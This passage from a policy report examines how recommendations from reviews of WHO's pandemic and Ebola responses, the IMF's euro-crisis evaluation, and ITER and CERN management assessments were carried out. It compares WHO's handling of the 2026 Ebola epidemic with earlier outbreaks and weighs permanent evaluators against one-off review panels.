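The co-chairs of the Independent Panel on COVID-19 later checked progress on its recommendations themselves. In *The power to lead for a safer world*, Johnson Sirleaf and Clark (2025) credited governments with two legal changes, the amended Regulations and the new Pandemic Agreement, but were much less satisfied with progress on money and leadership. In 2021 the panel had asked for a standing council of leaders to keep governments interested in pandemics, and none existed. It had also wanted $50–100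 billion to be ready for use in a pandemic. Governments had not arranged that, and the Pandemic Fund, which gives countries grants for preparedness, had received only $2.25 billion since 2022. WHO's budget for 2026–27 had also fallen by 21%, partly because the United States had announced that it was leaving.

A second follow-up on monitoring, the Independent Panel's *A World Safer from Pandemic Threats* (2026), describes many scorecards and assessments that have little connection to funding decisions. The panel interviewed more than 15 unnamed policymakers and experts. One, a specialist in pandemic finance, found the outside assessments of countries very useful but said that acting on the results was "another story". So these assessments, which looked like progress in 2017, had not reliably led to spending nine years later.

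Moon and colleagues called for a permanent, independent body to hold governments and organizations to account. The closest existing body is the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018 and which is due to close by early 2027. In allAfrica's *Why Africa* (2026), a virologist and former health administrator judged that many countries had left most of the board's recommendations unimplemented.

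The panel's third follow-up, in October 2026, was about mpox, a viral disease for which WHO declared international emergencies in 2022 and 2024. Cullinan (2026) reported the launch in *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'*. Els Torreele, who wrote the report, said that signs of a new variant and rising case numbers had appeared in 2023 but that "nobody was really listening until August 2024". Helen Clark argued that by the time anyone declares an emergency, the world is already acting too late for many people. The panel's 2021 report, by contrast, paid close attention to eight days in January 2020. If Clark is right, reviewers should spend less time on the date of the declaration and more on the months before it.

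The panel that wrote these follow-ups also wrote the original recommendations and has campaigned for them ever since, so it has little reason to ask whether governments were right to reject some. WHO paid for the original review, but foundations have funded the work since 2021, and they would have no reason to continue if the panel announced that the job was done. The panel's factual claims are still useful because outsiders can check them, for example by confirming whether a council of leaders exists. Its verdict that the world remains "dangerously underprepared" is a judgement.

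### Where the main recommendations stood in late 2026

The table follows eight recommendations from the year reviewers made them to the Ebola epidemic of 2026.

| Recommendation | Who had to act | What they did | In the 2026 Ebola epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be open about who advises the Director-General (2011) | WHO | Stopped keeping the names secret | The Emergency Committee's chair spoke to reporters the day after its first meeting |
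| Create an emergency fund (2011, 2015) | WHO to open it, donors to fill it | Opened; $31.5 million of $100 million received by December 2016 | $3.9 million approved by 20 May |
| Merge WHO's outbreak and humanitarian units (2015) | WHO, with governments' approval | Health Emergencies Programme created in 2016 | One incident manager ran WHO's response |
| Add an alert below a full emergency (2015) | Governments | Not done; they added a level above it | Tedros went straight to a full emergency |
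| Raise member states' regular contributions (2015, 2021) | Governments | Refused a 5% rise in 2015, agreed to increases later | WHO worked with a reduced budget |
| Strengthen the Regulations (2021) | Governments | Amended in 2024, in force since 19 September 2025 | Tedros used the new categories of alarm |
| Agree a pandemic treaty (2021) | Governments | Adopted in May 2025, not yet in force | No legal effect |
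| Keep $50–100 billion ready for a pandemic (2021) | Governments | Not done | Not tested, since this was not a pandemic |

The refusal in 2015 is striking because the proposed 5% rise would have lifted the guaranteed part of WHO's budget only from about 20% to 21%, as Moon and colleagues pointed out. Donors supplied the rest and usually tied it to their own priorities. Several of the Ebola reviewers feared that a Director-General who depended on a few governments would hesitate to raise an alarm they disliked.

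Countries cannot sign or ratify the Pandemic Agreement until they settle one annex, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). The annex would require countries to quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and would give them fair access to the vaccines and medicines that others develop from them. Negotiators did not finish it in time for the Health Assembly of May 2026. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reported that in November they were aiming for the next Assembly, in May 2027.

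Even then the agreement would need ratifying. Johnson Sirleaf and Clark wanted governments to aim for at least 60 ratifications within two years of settling the annex. If governments met both dates, the agreement could enter into force around May 2029, eight years after the panel called for a treaty. The underlying dispute predates that call. Countries where outbreaks start don't want to share samples without a promise of vaccines, while countries with vaccine factories don't want to promise too much. WHO already had a framework for sharing influenza viruses and the benefits from them, and several of the Ebola reviewers wanted to extend it to other pathogens. A committee convened by WHO advised against this at the end of 2016, and nobody opened talks on an alternative at the time.

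### What WHO could do alone

WHO needed little or no help from governments to name its advisers, reorganize its emergency staff and release money it already had, and it did all three. Larger contributions, money for a pandemic and a treaty depended on governments, and they came late or not at all. This record alone doesn't justify addressing every recommendation to the organization and none to governments.

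The amended Regulations don't fit that conclusion. They needed the agreement of governments and have been in force since 2025, four years after the COVID-19 reviews. But they required relatively little money. The amendments create a mechanism to coordinate funding, which Johnson Sirleaf and Clark noted brings no additional funds. Whether a recommendation is carried out may therefore depend more on its cost than on whether it needs governments' consent. Governments sometimes accept new duties but are slower to fund them.

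WHO also failed to carry out some recommendations that needed little money from governments. By 2017 it had introduced neither a transparency policy nor a system of accountability. The emergencies programme gave the Director-General more staff and a clearer chain of command, while a system of accountability would have made the Director-General easier to criticize. One audit cannot prove that accountability was neglected for this reason, and WHO's managers were busy with Zika and yellow fever at the time. Still, a board should pay closest attention to recommendations that the organization's head has a personal reason to neglect.

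When governments judge a head on a past review, they should consider which recommendations the head had the power to carry out. It was fair to ask Chan about the accountability system, but it would have been unfair to blame her for an emergency fund that donors had left two-thirds empty. Reviewers can help by listing separately what the head can do alone, what the head must propose to governments, and what only governments can do. Each government could then state by a fixed date which of the recommendations addressed to it it accepts, which it rejects, and how much it will pay.

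### The missing intermediate alert

The Ebola panel proposed an alert level below a full emergency, and Moon and colleagues listed this idea among the points on which the seven reports agreed. In 2024, governments instead added a higher level, the pandemic emergency. An international health emergency is now WHO's second-highest alert, as Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* noted. A Director-General who is unsure whether an outbreak is serious enough to be declared an international emergency still faces the yes-or-no choice that the panel complained about.

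The case for a lower alert is that a head will use it sooner if it does less harm. Governments might hold back from closing borders if WHO told them that an outbreak was serious but not yet an emergency. But a nervous head could issue the lower alert and then put off the full one, claiming to have acted. Many governments also did little after the full alert of January 2020, and they would be even more likely to ignore a weaker one. David Fidler argued that calling an Emergency Committee meeting already serves part of the same purpose.

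The lack of a lower alert seems to have caused little delay in the 2026 epidemic. WHO received its first warning on 5 May and Tedros declared an emergency on 17 May, so a lower alert could have come at most twelve days earlier. Such an alert might have been useful during that time, because WHO had reports of a deadly unknown illness but no laboratory result. But WHO staff would have had to recognize how serious the reports were before issuing any alert.

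### How fast WHO acted in 2014 and 2026

The warning of 5 May came from Mongbwalu, a gold-mining town in the Congolese province of Ituri. According to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), it reported an unknown illness with high mortality and the deaths of four health workers within four days. Response teams investigated, and on 15 May a laboratory in Kinshasa identified the Bundibugyo virus. The Congolese government declared an outbreak the same day. Tedros declared the international emergency on 17 May, according to WHO headquarters, though WHO's regional office for Africa dates his decision to 16 May. The difference is trivial here, but such discrepancies are a good reason for reviewers to build their chronology from original documents.

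| | West Africa, 2014 | DRC and Uganda, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the declaration | Almost five months after the outbreak had taken hold | 12 days after the first alert reached WHO |
| Emergency Committee | Advised before the declaration | Met two days after the declaration |
| Approved vaccine or treatment for the virus | None | None |
| Toll | More than 26,000 people infected and 11,000 dead by May 2015 | 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths in the DRC by 29 November |

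The first row makes WHO look slightly better than it should, because the two delays are measured from different starting points. According to *DRC's Ebola Lessons* (Kapila, 2026), an opinion column for Health Policy Watch, the four health workers died in April. Counting from the beginning of April gives a delay of under seven weeks, which is still much shorter than in 2014.

Kapila thinks that WHO and the Congolese authorities missed the most important signal, which was that several health workers died within days of one another. Malaria and typhoid are common in Ituri but mostly kill patients, not the people who nurse them, so a cluster of deaths among health workers probably means a haemorrhagic fever such as Ebola. Similar clusters marked outbreaks in 1976, 1995 and 2000. He also complains that the alert of 5 May did not immediately worry anyone in Geneva. He offers no internal document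 to show this, and teams did go to Mongbwalu, so a reviewer would need WHO's messages from those ten days to check his claim.

Part of the delay may have an innocent explanation. WHO warned in its recommendations of 22 May that GeneXpert, an automated testing system, cannot detect the Bundibugyo virus. If local laboratories relied on it, a negative result could have misled investigators, though WHO did not claim that this had happened.

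The virus had been spreading long before Tedros acted. According to WHO, eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and he said in the declaration that the outbreak was potentially much larger than reported.

### Why a fast alarm did not stop the epidemic

The epidemic grew for months after the declaration. The counts below, originally from WHO, cover the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Those after May appeared in Dönmez's *WHO says Ebola outbreak in Congo tops 2,400 cases, nearly 1,000 deaths* (2026), Pan-African News Wire's *Ebola Disease Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026) and Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026).

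| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | 8 | 80 suspected |
| 20 May | 51 | 139 suspected |
| 21 July | 2,423 | 967 |
| 20 October | 9,704 | 4,687 |
| 29 November | 12,366 | 6,082 |

These figures work out to about 560 new cases a week between July and October and about 470 a week after that. So the epidemic had stopped accelerating by the autumn, but it was still not under control. WHO's incident manager, Thierno Balde, had said in July that the response was still "in a phase of catching up".

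Responders were finding patients too late. In a joint statement on 15 November, the agencies reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, with two-thirds of confirmed deaths happening in communities and not in treatment centres. Those patients could infect relatives and mourners before anyone isolated them. Fighting kept health teams out of some areas. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the response in North Kivu province too slow and said responders had "dramatically overlooked" Haut-Uélé, according to Infokava.

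The same statement also listed successes. Responders had expanded from two laboratories to more than two dozen and carried out safe burials for almost 90% of registered deaths. They had brought most of the early centres of the epidemic under control, including Mongbwalu, and new cases in the city of Bunia had halved. The agencies were describing their own work, so their account should be read with some caution. But the pattern suggests that the methods worked where people could apply them, while the virus spread to new places, from three health zones in May to 67 by the time of the statement.

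Uganda did far better than the DRC under the same declaration. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that Uganda had no new cases after 16 July. The committee praised Uganda's government but called the epidemic's growth in the DRC a matter of "grave concern". Uganda also had an easier task, because it started with two known patients who had travelled from the DRC, while the DRC had hundreds of undetected infections in a war zone.

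The lack of a vaccine clearly hurt the response. After 2014, the Ebola reviewers recommended more public money for research on diseases that companies neglect because the patients are poor. Scientists had known about the Bundibugyo virus since a 2007 outbreak in Uganda, but there was still no approved vaccine against it in May 2026. Vaccination of patients' contacts with an experimental vaccine reportedly began only on 30 November. The lack of a vaccine can't be the whole explanation, though. There was also none in 2012, during the DRC's previous Bundibugyo outbreak. That outbreak ended after about three months and 59 cases, according to allAfrica's *What Is the Bundibugyo Virus Disease?* (2026).

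The most instructive comparison is with the Ebola epidemic of 2018–20, which struck the same two provinces, North Kivu and Ituri, also during armed conflict. Tedros took almost a year to declare it an international emergency, in July 2019, and it killed about 2,300 people. The 2026 epidemic was declared an emergency within days, yet it killed far more people in six months. This doesn't mean that declaring late is better, because health workers in 2018 had a vaccine that worked against the virus they faced and found the outbreak under different conditions. But the comparison does show that a prompt declaration does not ensure that an epidemic is controlled.

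Reviewers of the 2026 response will therefore need to judge the declaration of 17 May separately from the rest of the response. Tedros acted on strong evidence two days after the laboratory result, so the death toll does not make his decision a bad one. But his speed does not excuse whatever went wrong before 5 May or after 17 May. A panel that looked only at the declaration would probably praise him, and might learn very little about why so many people died.

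### Why the comparison cannot prove that the reviews worked

The record between 2015 and 2026 does not support the simple explanation that WHO raised the alarm quickly in 2026 because the Ebola panel had criticized it for being slow in 2015.

| Emergency | Declared | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | August 2014 | Almost five months after the outbreak had taken hold |
| Ebola, DRC | July 2019 | Almost a year after the government announced the outbreak |
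| COVID-19 | January 2020 | 30 days after WHO learned of the cases |
| Ebola, DRC and Uganda | May 2026 | 12 days after WHO received the alert |

The second delay was longer than the first, which suggests that the Ebola panel's criticism had not changed how Directors-General behave. WHO did send staff and vaccine to the DRC well before the 2019 declaration, so it had learned something about responding early. But the timing of the declaration, which the panel had criticized most sharply, did not improve until 2020 at the earliest.

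Factors other than the reviews could explain why Tedros acted quickly in 2026. He had already been criticized for his timing on COVID-19. Any competent head would have been alarmed that the virus had reached a foreign capital, that there was no vaccine, and that eight of the first 13 samples were positive. Tedros was also in his last term, so he did not have to worry about re-election.

Nobody can know how the epidemic would have gone with a later declaration. It might have killed many more people, if the alarm brought in money and staff that would otherwise have come weeks later, or it might have gone much the same way. Kapila had a similar problem when he tried to work out how much of the failure was due to conflict and how much to weak health services or international organizations. He concluded from public data that nobody could separate them. One group of researchers he cites found no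 significant short-term link between violence and the spread of Ebola in the DRC, and only a modest one over a whole outbreak.

The evidence that a review influenced a change is stronger when the change closely matches what reviewers asked for and follows soon afterwards. The Health Emergencies Programme meets both conditions, but no single panel can be credited with it. Several other reviewers wanted much the same thing, and WHO had just failed publicly, which might have been enough to prompt the change by itself.

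Internal documents could bring more certainty. A briefing note that quoted the Ebola panel to argue for an early declaration would be good evidence that the report mattered on 17 May. So would testimony from the officials who advised Tedros that weekend, provided that reviewers asked an open question before mentioning the panel. The order matters because a head who has just acted boldly will readily agree, if prompted, that he learned from the past.

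### Whether anyone will review the response of 2026

A news search in late 2026 found no order for an outside review of how WHO handled the epidemic. WHO has a standing committee that oversees its emergencies programme and reports to the Health Assembly.

If governments wait until the Assembly of May 2027 to commission a review, they will do so at the meeting where they choose Tedros's successor, and he will have left or be about to leave when the reviewers report. The review could still help the next Director-General, but governments would have few ways left to act on a finding against Tedros. The Executive Board could order a review sooner, as it did in January 2015.

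The reviewers should begin with the weeks before 5 May. They would need to find out who knew about the dead health workers in April, what tests local laboratories ran, and when each message reached Kinshasa, WHO's regional office for Africa in Brazzaville, and Geneva. With little extra work, they could also check whether old recommendations were followed, by tracing the $3.9 million from the emergency fund to the people it was supposed to pay and by counting the governments that restricted travel against WHO's advice. WHO asked every government in May to report such restrictions, so it should already have some of that evidence.

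## Permanent evaluators as an alternative to one-off panels

Governments that want a one-off panel after an emergency have to agree to create it, find members and hire staff. A permanent evaluator is already in place when the emergency begins, and can return years later to see whether anything changed. But evaluators who deal with the same managers every year may grow too close to them, or governments may get used to ignoring their reports.

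The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and WHO both have permanent evaluators. The IMF's evaluation office answers to its board, while WHO's committee has closer ties to the Director-General.

### How the IMF's evaluation office works

The IMF's staff work under a Managing Director. Its Executive Board represents the member states, approves loans and appoints the director of the Independent Evaluation Office, which completed its first evaluation in 2002. A typical evaluation goes through six steps:

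1. The office studies a topic for about 18 months, or about 12 if the topic is narrow, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Possible Topics for Future Evaluations*.
2. It sends a draft to the IMF's staff for comment.
3. The Managing Director replies in writing to each recommendation.
4. The Board discusses the report and the reply, and decides which recommendations to endorse.
5. Management writes a plan for carrying out the endorsed recommendations.
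6. The staff report to the Board on their progress, most recently after a year.

Steps 3 and 4 improve on WHO's one-off reviews by requiring both the organization's head and the governments to take a position on each recommendation.

### The evaluation of the euro crisis loans

In spring 2010 Greece could no longer borrow from investors at interest rates it could afford, and it asked European governments and the IMF for help. The IMF's rules allowed an exceptionally large loan only if there was a "high probability" that the country's debt was sustainable, and many of the IMF's senior staff did not believe Greece met this condition. The IMF could have insisted that private creditors accept losses first, but the European Commission, the European Central Bank and some governments firmly opposed that. On 9 May the IMF's Board approved a loan of about €30 billion without requiring these losses,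 and changed the rule to permit it. Greek output fell by more than 25% between 2007 and 2013.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal* (2016) examined whether the IMF had managed the crisis appropriately, whether working with Europe had compromised its economic judgement, and what it could have done differently. The evaluators interviewed current and former Managing Directors, Board members, staff, and officials from national governments and European institutions. Outside experts wrote background papers, and two former Managing Directors were among those who commented on a draft.

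The office had difficulty getting documents. Staff had prepared many of them outside the normal channels and kept some in personal files, and nobody could find written records on some sensitive matters. The office waited more than a year for some documents. It received certain sensitive ones only after the Managing Director stepped in, when the draft had already gone to staff for comment. As a result, the office sometimes could not establish who had made a decision or what that person had known.

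That is a serious failure for a review that might be used to judge an organization's head, and it happened even though the evaluators' office is inside the organization and has worked with its files for years. But the evaluators described the problem in detail, whereas the influenza and Ebola reviewers at WHO reported "unfettered" access and no refusals.

The office also had to argue about what it could examine. Under its terms of reference, it is to avoid interfering with current programmes. Several Board members and senior officials claimed that this barred it from examining even the cancelled Greek loan of 2010, because a second loan had continued it. The office examined the 2010 loan anyway, but left out the second one and a loan to Cyprus. The Board had interpreted the same wording much less strictly in 2002, when it strongly supported evaluating a loan to Brazil that was still running.

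The evaluators found senior staff divided into three camps over the Greek decision. Some thought Greece could manage without imposing losses on creditors. Others thought the debt was doubtful and wanted to impose losses at once. The rest shared those doubts but considered losses impossible to arrange in time or too dangerous for other countries. Dominique Strauss-Kahn, then Managing Director, went along with what European governments had already decided.

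The evaluators did not say whether Strauss-Kahn's choice was defensible, because they had ruled out judging the merits of decisions. They said that in early 2010 the IMF could have discussed all the options openly with the Board and estimated how far the crisis would spread under each one. This criticism is fairly safe from hindsight bias, since internal documents showed that many staff and Board members were aware of the problems at the time.

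The finding about the rule change is the most damaging. On 15 April 2010 the staff sent the Board a preliminary assessment that Greece met all the conditions for an exceptional loan. The evaluators saw no written evidence that the staff corrected this before the formal loan request. Then, without advance notice, the staff proposed the rule change in two sentences of their report on the loan. Few Board members understood what the sentences meant until one of them raised the matter during the meeting.

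### What the Managing Director and the Board did with the findings

The Board discussed the evaluation on 19 July 2016, five years after Strauss-Kahn had resigned. His successor, Christine Lagarde, had written the reply, so Strauss-Kahn, who made the decision in 2010, never had to answer the findings as head. Lagarde called the loans "a success, albeit a qualified one" and argued that they had bought time for Europe to build rescue funds when many people feared another shock like the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers. She and the Board responded to the five recommendations as follows.

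| Recommendation | Lagarde's reply | The Board's position |
|---|---|---|
| Limit political intervention in technical analysis | Supported the principle, rejected the premise and saw no need for new procedures | Broadly agreed with the principle; some members saw merit in new procedures |
| Follow agreed policies and change them only after careful deliberation | Broadly supported it, but considered existing checks adequate | Supported the principle; most members considered existing checks adequate |
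| Clarify how the rules on loans apply to countries that share a currency | Supported it | Supported it |
| Set a policy on working with regional lenders | Supported it; a paper was already planned | Supported it, but wanted flexibility |
| Reaffirm the commitment to accountability and independent evaluation | Supported it | Supported it, and noted the trouble over documents "with concern" |

The summary table in Lagarde's statement lists her position on the first recommendation as "Qualified Support", even though she saw no need to do anything new about it. A tally of the replies would therefore show that she supported all five recommendations, at least in part. Because heads can support a recommendation without committing to any new action, boards should ask them what they will do about each one and by when.

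The IMF published management's implementation plan in March 2017, eight months after the Board's discussion and almost seven years after the Greek loan (IMF 2017). The Board had already made the most concrete correction in January 2016, while the evaluation was still under way, by abolishing the exception created for Greece. The evaluators may have added to the pressure for this, but IMF staff had been rethinking the Greek loan for years. In a 2013 internal review, staff concluded that imposing losses on creditors at the outset would have been better for Greece.

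The latest monitoring figures cover all of the office's recent evaluations. Over the year to the Board's discussion in November 2025, staff completed 24 of the 48 actions they were tracking under 11 implementation plans, or 50%, according to the IMF. Ghana News Prime's *The Fifteenth Periodic Monitoring Report (PMR) of the IMF is now complete* put the earlier yearly average at 35%. This is a clear improvement, but IMF staff prepare the monitoring report, so they are assessing their own organization's work.

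The IMF Independent Evaluation Office later evaluated the whole policy on exceptional loans. The follow-up documents it lists include an implementation plan on the policy from October 2025, more than 15 years after the Greek loan.

### WHO's standing committee on emergencies

The Ebola panel wanted an independent board to oversee WHO's emergency work. WHO created the Independent Oversight and Advisory Committee in 2016, alongside the new Health Emergencies Programme. According to WHO's *Evaluation*, the Director-General established the committee, which assesses WHO's performance in emergencies, reviews the programme's money and staff, and guides its work. The Director-General also appoints the members, who are expected to advise the head and help steer the programme while also judging its performance.

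The committee at first reported to the Executive Board and the Health Assembly. Since 2018 its terms have called for a yearly report to the Assembly "through the Director-General", according to WHO. Tedros later asked for the committee to become permanent, and it adopted new terms to that effect in March 2023. In WHO's *Status of implementation of the recommendations* (2024), he described it as reporting "directly" to himself and the Assembly. The difference matters because a head who passes a report on to governments could delay it or ask for changes, though there is no evidence that Tedros has done either.

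Much of the committee's evidence comes from field visits, and WHO lists 16 between November 2016 and February 2025. Members visited the Democratic Republic of the Congo in April and May 2019, during an Ebola epidemic and more than two months before Tedros declared the epidemic an international emergency. They could see the response while it could still be changed. The committee also published an interim report on COVID-19 in 2020, the year before the Independent Panel's main report.

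Tedros reported that the committee had made 315 recommendations by March 2024, of which WHO or member states had fully implemented 201, or 64%. WHO had rejected only one. This rate is not comparable with the IMF's lower one, because it covers all recommendations since 2017, while the IMF's covers a single year's work on actions that were still open. The committee averaged 45 recommendations a year, which is too many for governments to follow closely. Only seven of the 315 were addressed to member states, although the committee complained repeatedly that the programme was short of money that only governments and other donors could provide.

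The committee's 2026 report warned about the programme's leadership, according to Ramakrishnan (2026) in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network. Governments had originally wanted the programme's executive director to rank as a deputy director-general and be chosen by competition. WHO had since lowered the post to assistant director-general, and Tedros now filled it by direct appointment. The executive director had also lost a permanent seat in the group where the Director-General meets the regional directors. The committee called this "a substantial erosion of the position's institutional authority".

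It also worried that WHO had been giving regional directors more and more control over decisions, staff and budgets in emergencies. The programme was supposed to have a single line of authority, because confusion between headquarters and the regions had hampered WHO in 2014. WHO had also lost 23% of its emergency workforce.

This is the best argument in WHO's record for a permanent evaluator. The Health Emergencies Programme was one of the clearest reforms to follow the Ebola reviews, and the reviewers had finished their work long before WHO began to weaken it. The committee noticed the change in 2023 and warned about it again in 2026. The change may have advantages, since regional directors are closer to outbreaks and may decide faster, and the passages Ramakrishnan quotes do not identify an emergency that it made worse. But governments should at least have debated whether they still wanted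 the programme they had approved.

Delegates had a good opportunity to act on the committee's report, which was on the Health Assembly's agenda when it met in the week after Tedros declared the 2026 Ebola emergency. According to WHO, they "noted" the report, which did not commit them to anything. Ramakrishnan writes that the concerns about management received little attention, while many governments responded to the shortage in WHO's emergency fund. The fund had $17.6 million in early April, against a target of $100 million. Nobody has shown that the weaker leadership structure slowed the Ebola response, but reviews of that response should examine whether it did.

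Governments also have their own standing committee. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Board Greenlights New Emergencies Committee* reported that the Executive Board created it to meet within 24 hours of an emergency declaration and to link the Director-General with member states. The committee can question the Director-General quickly, but it cannot replace an outside reviewer because its members are governments. According to WHO, the Board later asked the Director-General for a report on the mandates of all the bodies that oversee health emergencies. When several bodies watch the same programme, each may assume another is dealing with a problem.

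### Speed, expertise and public attention

Permanent evaluators are not necessarily faster than one-off panels. The IMF evaluation office's review of the euro crisis loans took about as long as the office now expects a normal evaluation to take, but it started almost five years after the Greek decision. The Ebola panel finished four months after Chan set it up. An existing office saves time only if its mandate lets it begin during a crisis. The IMF office's first formal evaluation policy, which Board members discussed in July 2025, may help because it provides for evaluations at an early stage.

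Automatic reviews are not always fast either. IMF staff are supposed to review every exceptional loan within a year of its end. Their review of the 2010 Greek loan took 14 months to reach the Board, and their review of the Portuguese loan was still unfinished almost two years after the loan expired. For deadlines to work, someone outside management must be able to ask why they were missed.

Permanent evaluators should know the organization better than newcomers. The IMF's evaluators understood loan conditions and economic forecasts well enough to challenge the staff on both. But people from the same profession can make the same mistakes, which is a good reason to bring in outsiders, as the IMF's evaluation office did. The fusion project ITER instead uses recurring management assessments by outsiders.

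Evaluators who know the organization well may also become too lenient. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the WHO committee's chair, Felicity Harvey, said that the emergencies programme's work had shown "a high degree of operational success", according to Devex's *Enough for Ebola but not for pandemics*. She may have been right, and her committee also had concerns, but the committee had been guiding the programme for years and was partly judging the results of its own advice.

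The IMF office faced a related complaint in June 2026 over an evaluation of the IMF's work on climate change. Federico Sibaja of the campaign group Recourse said that the recommendations "do not seem to live up to the findings", according to the Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026). An office that needs the Board's endorsement has a reason to recommend what the Board will accept. Sibaja's remark does not prove that the office did this, and campaigners often want more than evaluators think the evidence supports.

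A permanent evaluator can attract public attention when the subject is big enough. The *Wall Street Journal* called the 2016 evaluation a "rebuke" of the IMF, and a former Greek finance minister called it a "brutal assessment", according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMF “rebuked” over role in Troika and its lending* (2016). WHO's committee has had less success. When COVID-19 spread in 2020, its members already had four years of experience with the emergencies programme, but governments still asked for a new review. Part of the reason must be that governments wanted to examine the Regulations and WHO's wider role as well as the programme the committee oversees. Two former heads of government could also get a hearing from presidents and finance ministers that a technical committee could not.

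### Using both

The main strength of permanent evaluators is that they remember earlier reviews, but this has not given them much power. The IMF office made a recommendation about political influence in its first evaluation, in 2002, and a similar one in 2016, when Lagarde saw no need for new procedures. WHO's committee warned governments twice about the same drift in the emergencies programme. Neither body can make a board act, so a board that creates a permanent evaluator should bind itself to vote on each major recommendation and explain any it rejects.

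A one-off panel is still better for judging the head, provided that the head does not appoint it. The IMF office declined to judge the merits of the Greek decision, and WHO's committee is meant to assess a programme, not the Director-General's decision to declare an emergency. The committee's members would also have to keep working with the Director-General after criticizing him or her.

A permanent office could make a one-off panel much more effective. It could require staff to file emergency documents officially from the first day, including those prepared outside the usual channels, and give the panel a complete set when its work begins. After the panel disbands, the office could track its recommendations for as long as necessary. The IMF's evaluators might have learned who made the disputed decisions of 2010 if somebody had been collecting the documents at the time.

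## Reviews of laboratory directors: ITER, CERN and OpenAI

ITER, the international fusion project, replaced its director-general after an outside assessor recommended new leadership in 2013. CERN, the European physics laboratory, kept its director-general in 2002 although an outside committee criticized its management. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has commissioned two outside reviews. A law firm examined the 2023 removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, who kept his job after the review. Researchers investigated the behaviour of the company's AI agents after a hacking incident in 2026, but did not examine its management.

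Several governments own and run ITER and CERN, as they would a joint AI laboratory. OpenAI is a private company, but its reviewers had to deal with trade secrets and enormous computer records, as reviewers of a joint AI laboratory would.

### ITER: an assessment every two years

ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor in France for China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. These partners govern it through the ITER Council. By early 2014 the expected completion date had slipped from 2016 to 2020, and the estimated cost had tripled to at least €16 billion, according to a news report reposted on the blog The Dragon's Tales (2014).

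The ITER agreement requires a management assessment every two years. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Council approved the appointment of the assessor, Bill Madia, so the director-general, Osamu Motojima, did not have the final say. Madia had run two US national laboratories, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest.

The two previous assessments had been critical, but Madia's was much harsher. "The project is in a malaise and could drift out of control," his team warned, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*. The team made 11 recommendations, including replacing Motojima and cutting the number of senior managers by at least half. It also wanted a realistic schedule, less bureaucracy and a stronger culture of nuclear safety.

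Fusion Power Associates, a US foundation that promotes fusion research, reproduced the wording on leadership. Madia's team told the Council to "identify and attract new project leadership" with experience of large projects and "sensitivity to the international nature of ITER". The recommendation was clear, but Motojima had little to answer because the team described the successor it wanted and not what he had done wrong.

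Motojima may not have caused the worst problems. The assessment called ITER's decision-making "ill-defined and poorly implemented", and the article *Pull together for fusion* traced the trouble to how governments had set ITER up. Each partner supplied a deputy director-general, who ran a large department and also officially represented that partner, which made the deputies hard for the director-general to overrule. Robert Iotti, who chaired the Council, said that the assessment could be read as an indictment of Motojima but that some of the obstacles he faced were outside his control. Motojima was also ITER's second director-general, so changing the leader had already failed once to fix the project's problems.

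The Council could still have been right to replace Motojima, because someone had to push through a new structure and he may not have been the best person to do it. But that is a judgement about who should lead next, and it doesn't establish that he was personally to blame for the delays. A council should say whether it is replacing a director because he is to blame or because someone else would be better at the work ahead.

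### How the ITER assessment became public

The Council announced in a press release on 21 November (ITER, 2013) that it had received the assessment and would "formulate and execute a plan of actions" in line with it. It did not mention that the assessor wanted a new director-general.

ITER never officially published the assessment, but someone leaked the executive summary to the *New Yorker*, which published it. By February 2014 Iotti was telling reporters that the assessment "didn't mince words".

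Confidentiality lets an assessor be blunter and gives the head time to respond before the press does. But it also lets a council shelve a report that embarrasses its own members. At ITER, the leak and pressure in the US Congress to leave the project made that much harder. *Physics Today* named that pressure alongside the assessment as a reason for the reforms, so the assessment alone doesn't fully explain the change of leader.

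The change was slow in any case, coming 16 months after the Council received the assessment. The Council chose Bernard Bigot, the head of France's atomic energy commission, according to Science's *ITER fusion project names French nuclear official as new chief*. It appointed him in March 2015 and endorsed an action plan that responded partly to Madia's findings, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. For most of those 16 months, ITER had a director-general whom an official assessor had recommended replacing. A construction project can tolerate such a delay, but it would be dangerous for an organization whose head may need to make an urgent decision.

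### CERN: a committee that reported to the governments

In autumn 2001 CERN revealed that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator it was building near Geneva, would exceed its budget by 850 million Swiss francs (then about $574 million), according to Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002). That December the CERN Council, which represents the member states, set up an External Review Committee.

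According to CERN's announcement of the committee, it had to make a "comprehensive factual analysis" of the collider and CERN's other science, and report to the Council, not to the director-general, Luciano Maiani. Robert Aymar, then the director of ITER, chaired it. Five internal task forces that Maiani had set up worked on savings and management at the same time, according to CERN Courier, the laboratory's magazine.

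The committee presented its report on 21 June 2002, after five months of enquiries and interviews with managers and staff. In the CERN Bulletin interview *A view from outside*, Aymar repeatedly called the investigation "deep" and "open", but he chaired the committee and could be expected to describe its work favourably.

The committee thought the collider's design was excellent but blamed the crisis on "serious weaknesses" in cost awareness and control, contract management and financial reporting (CERN, 2002). It recommended "earned value" reporting, which compares the work a team has finished with the work it had planned and the money it has spent. If a team has spent 60% of its budget on 40% of its work, managers can see the overrun in time to act. The committee also wanted CERN to stop accounting for staff and materials separately.

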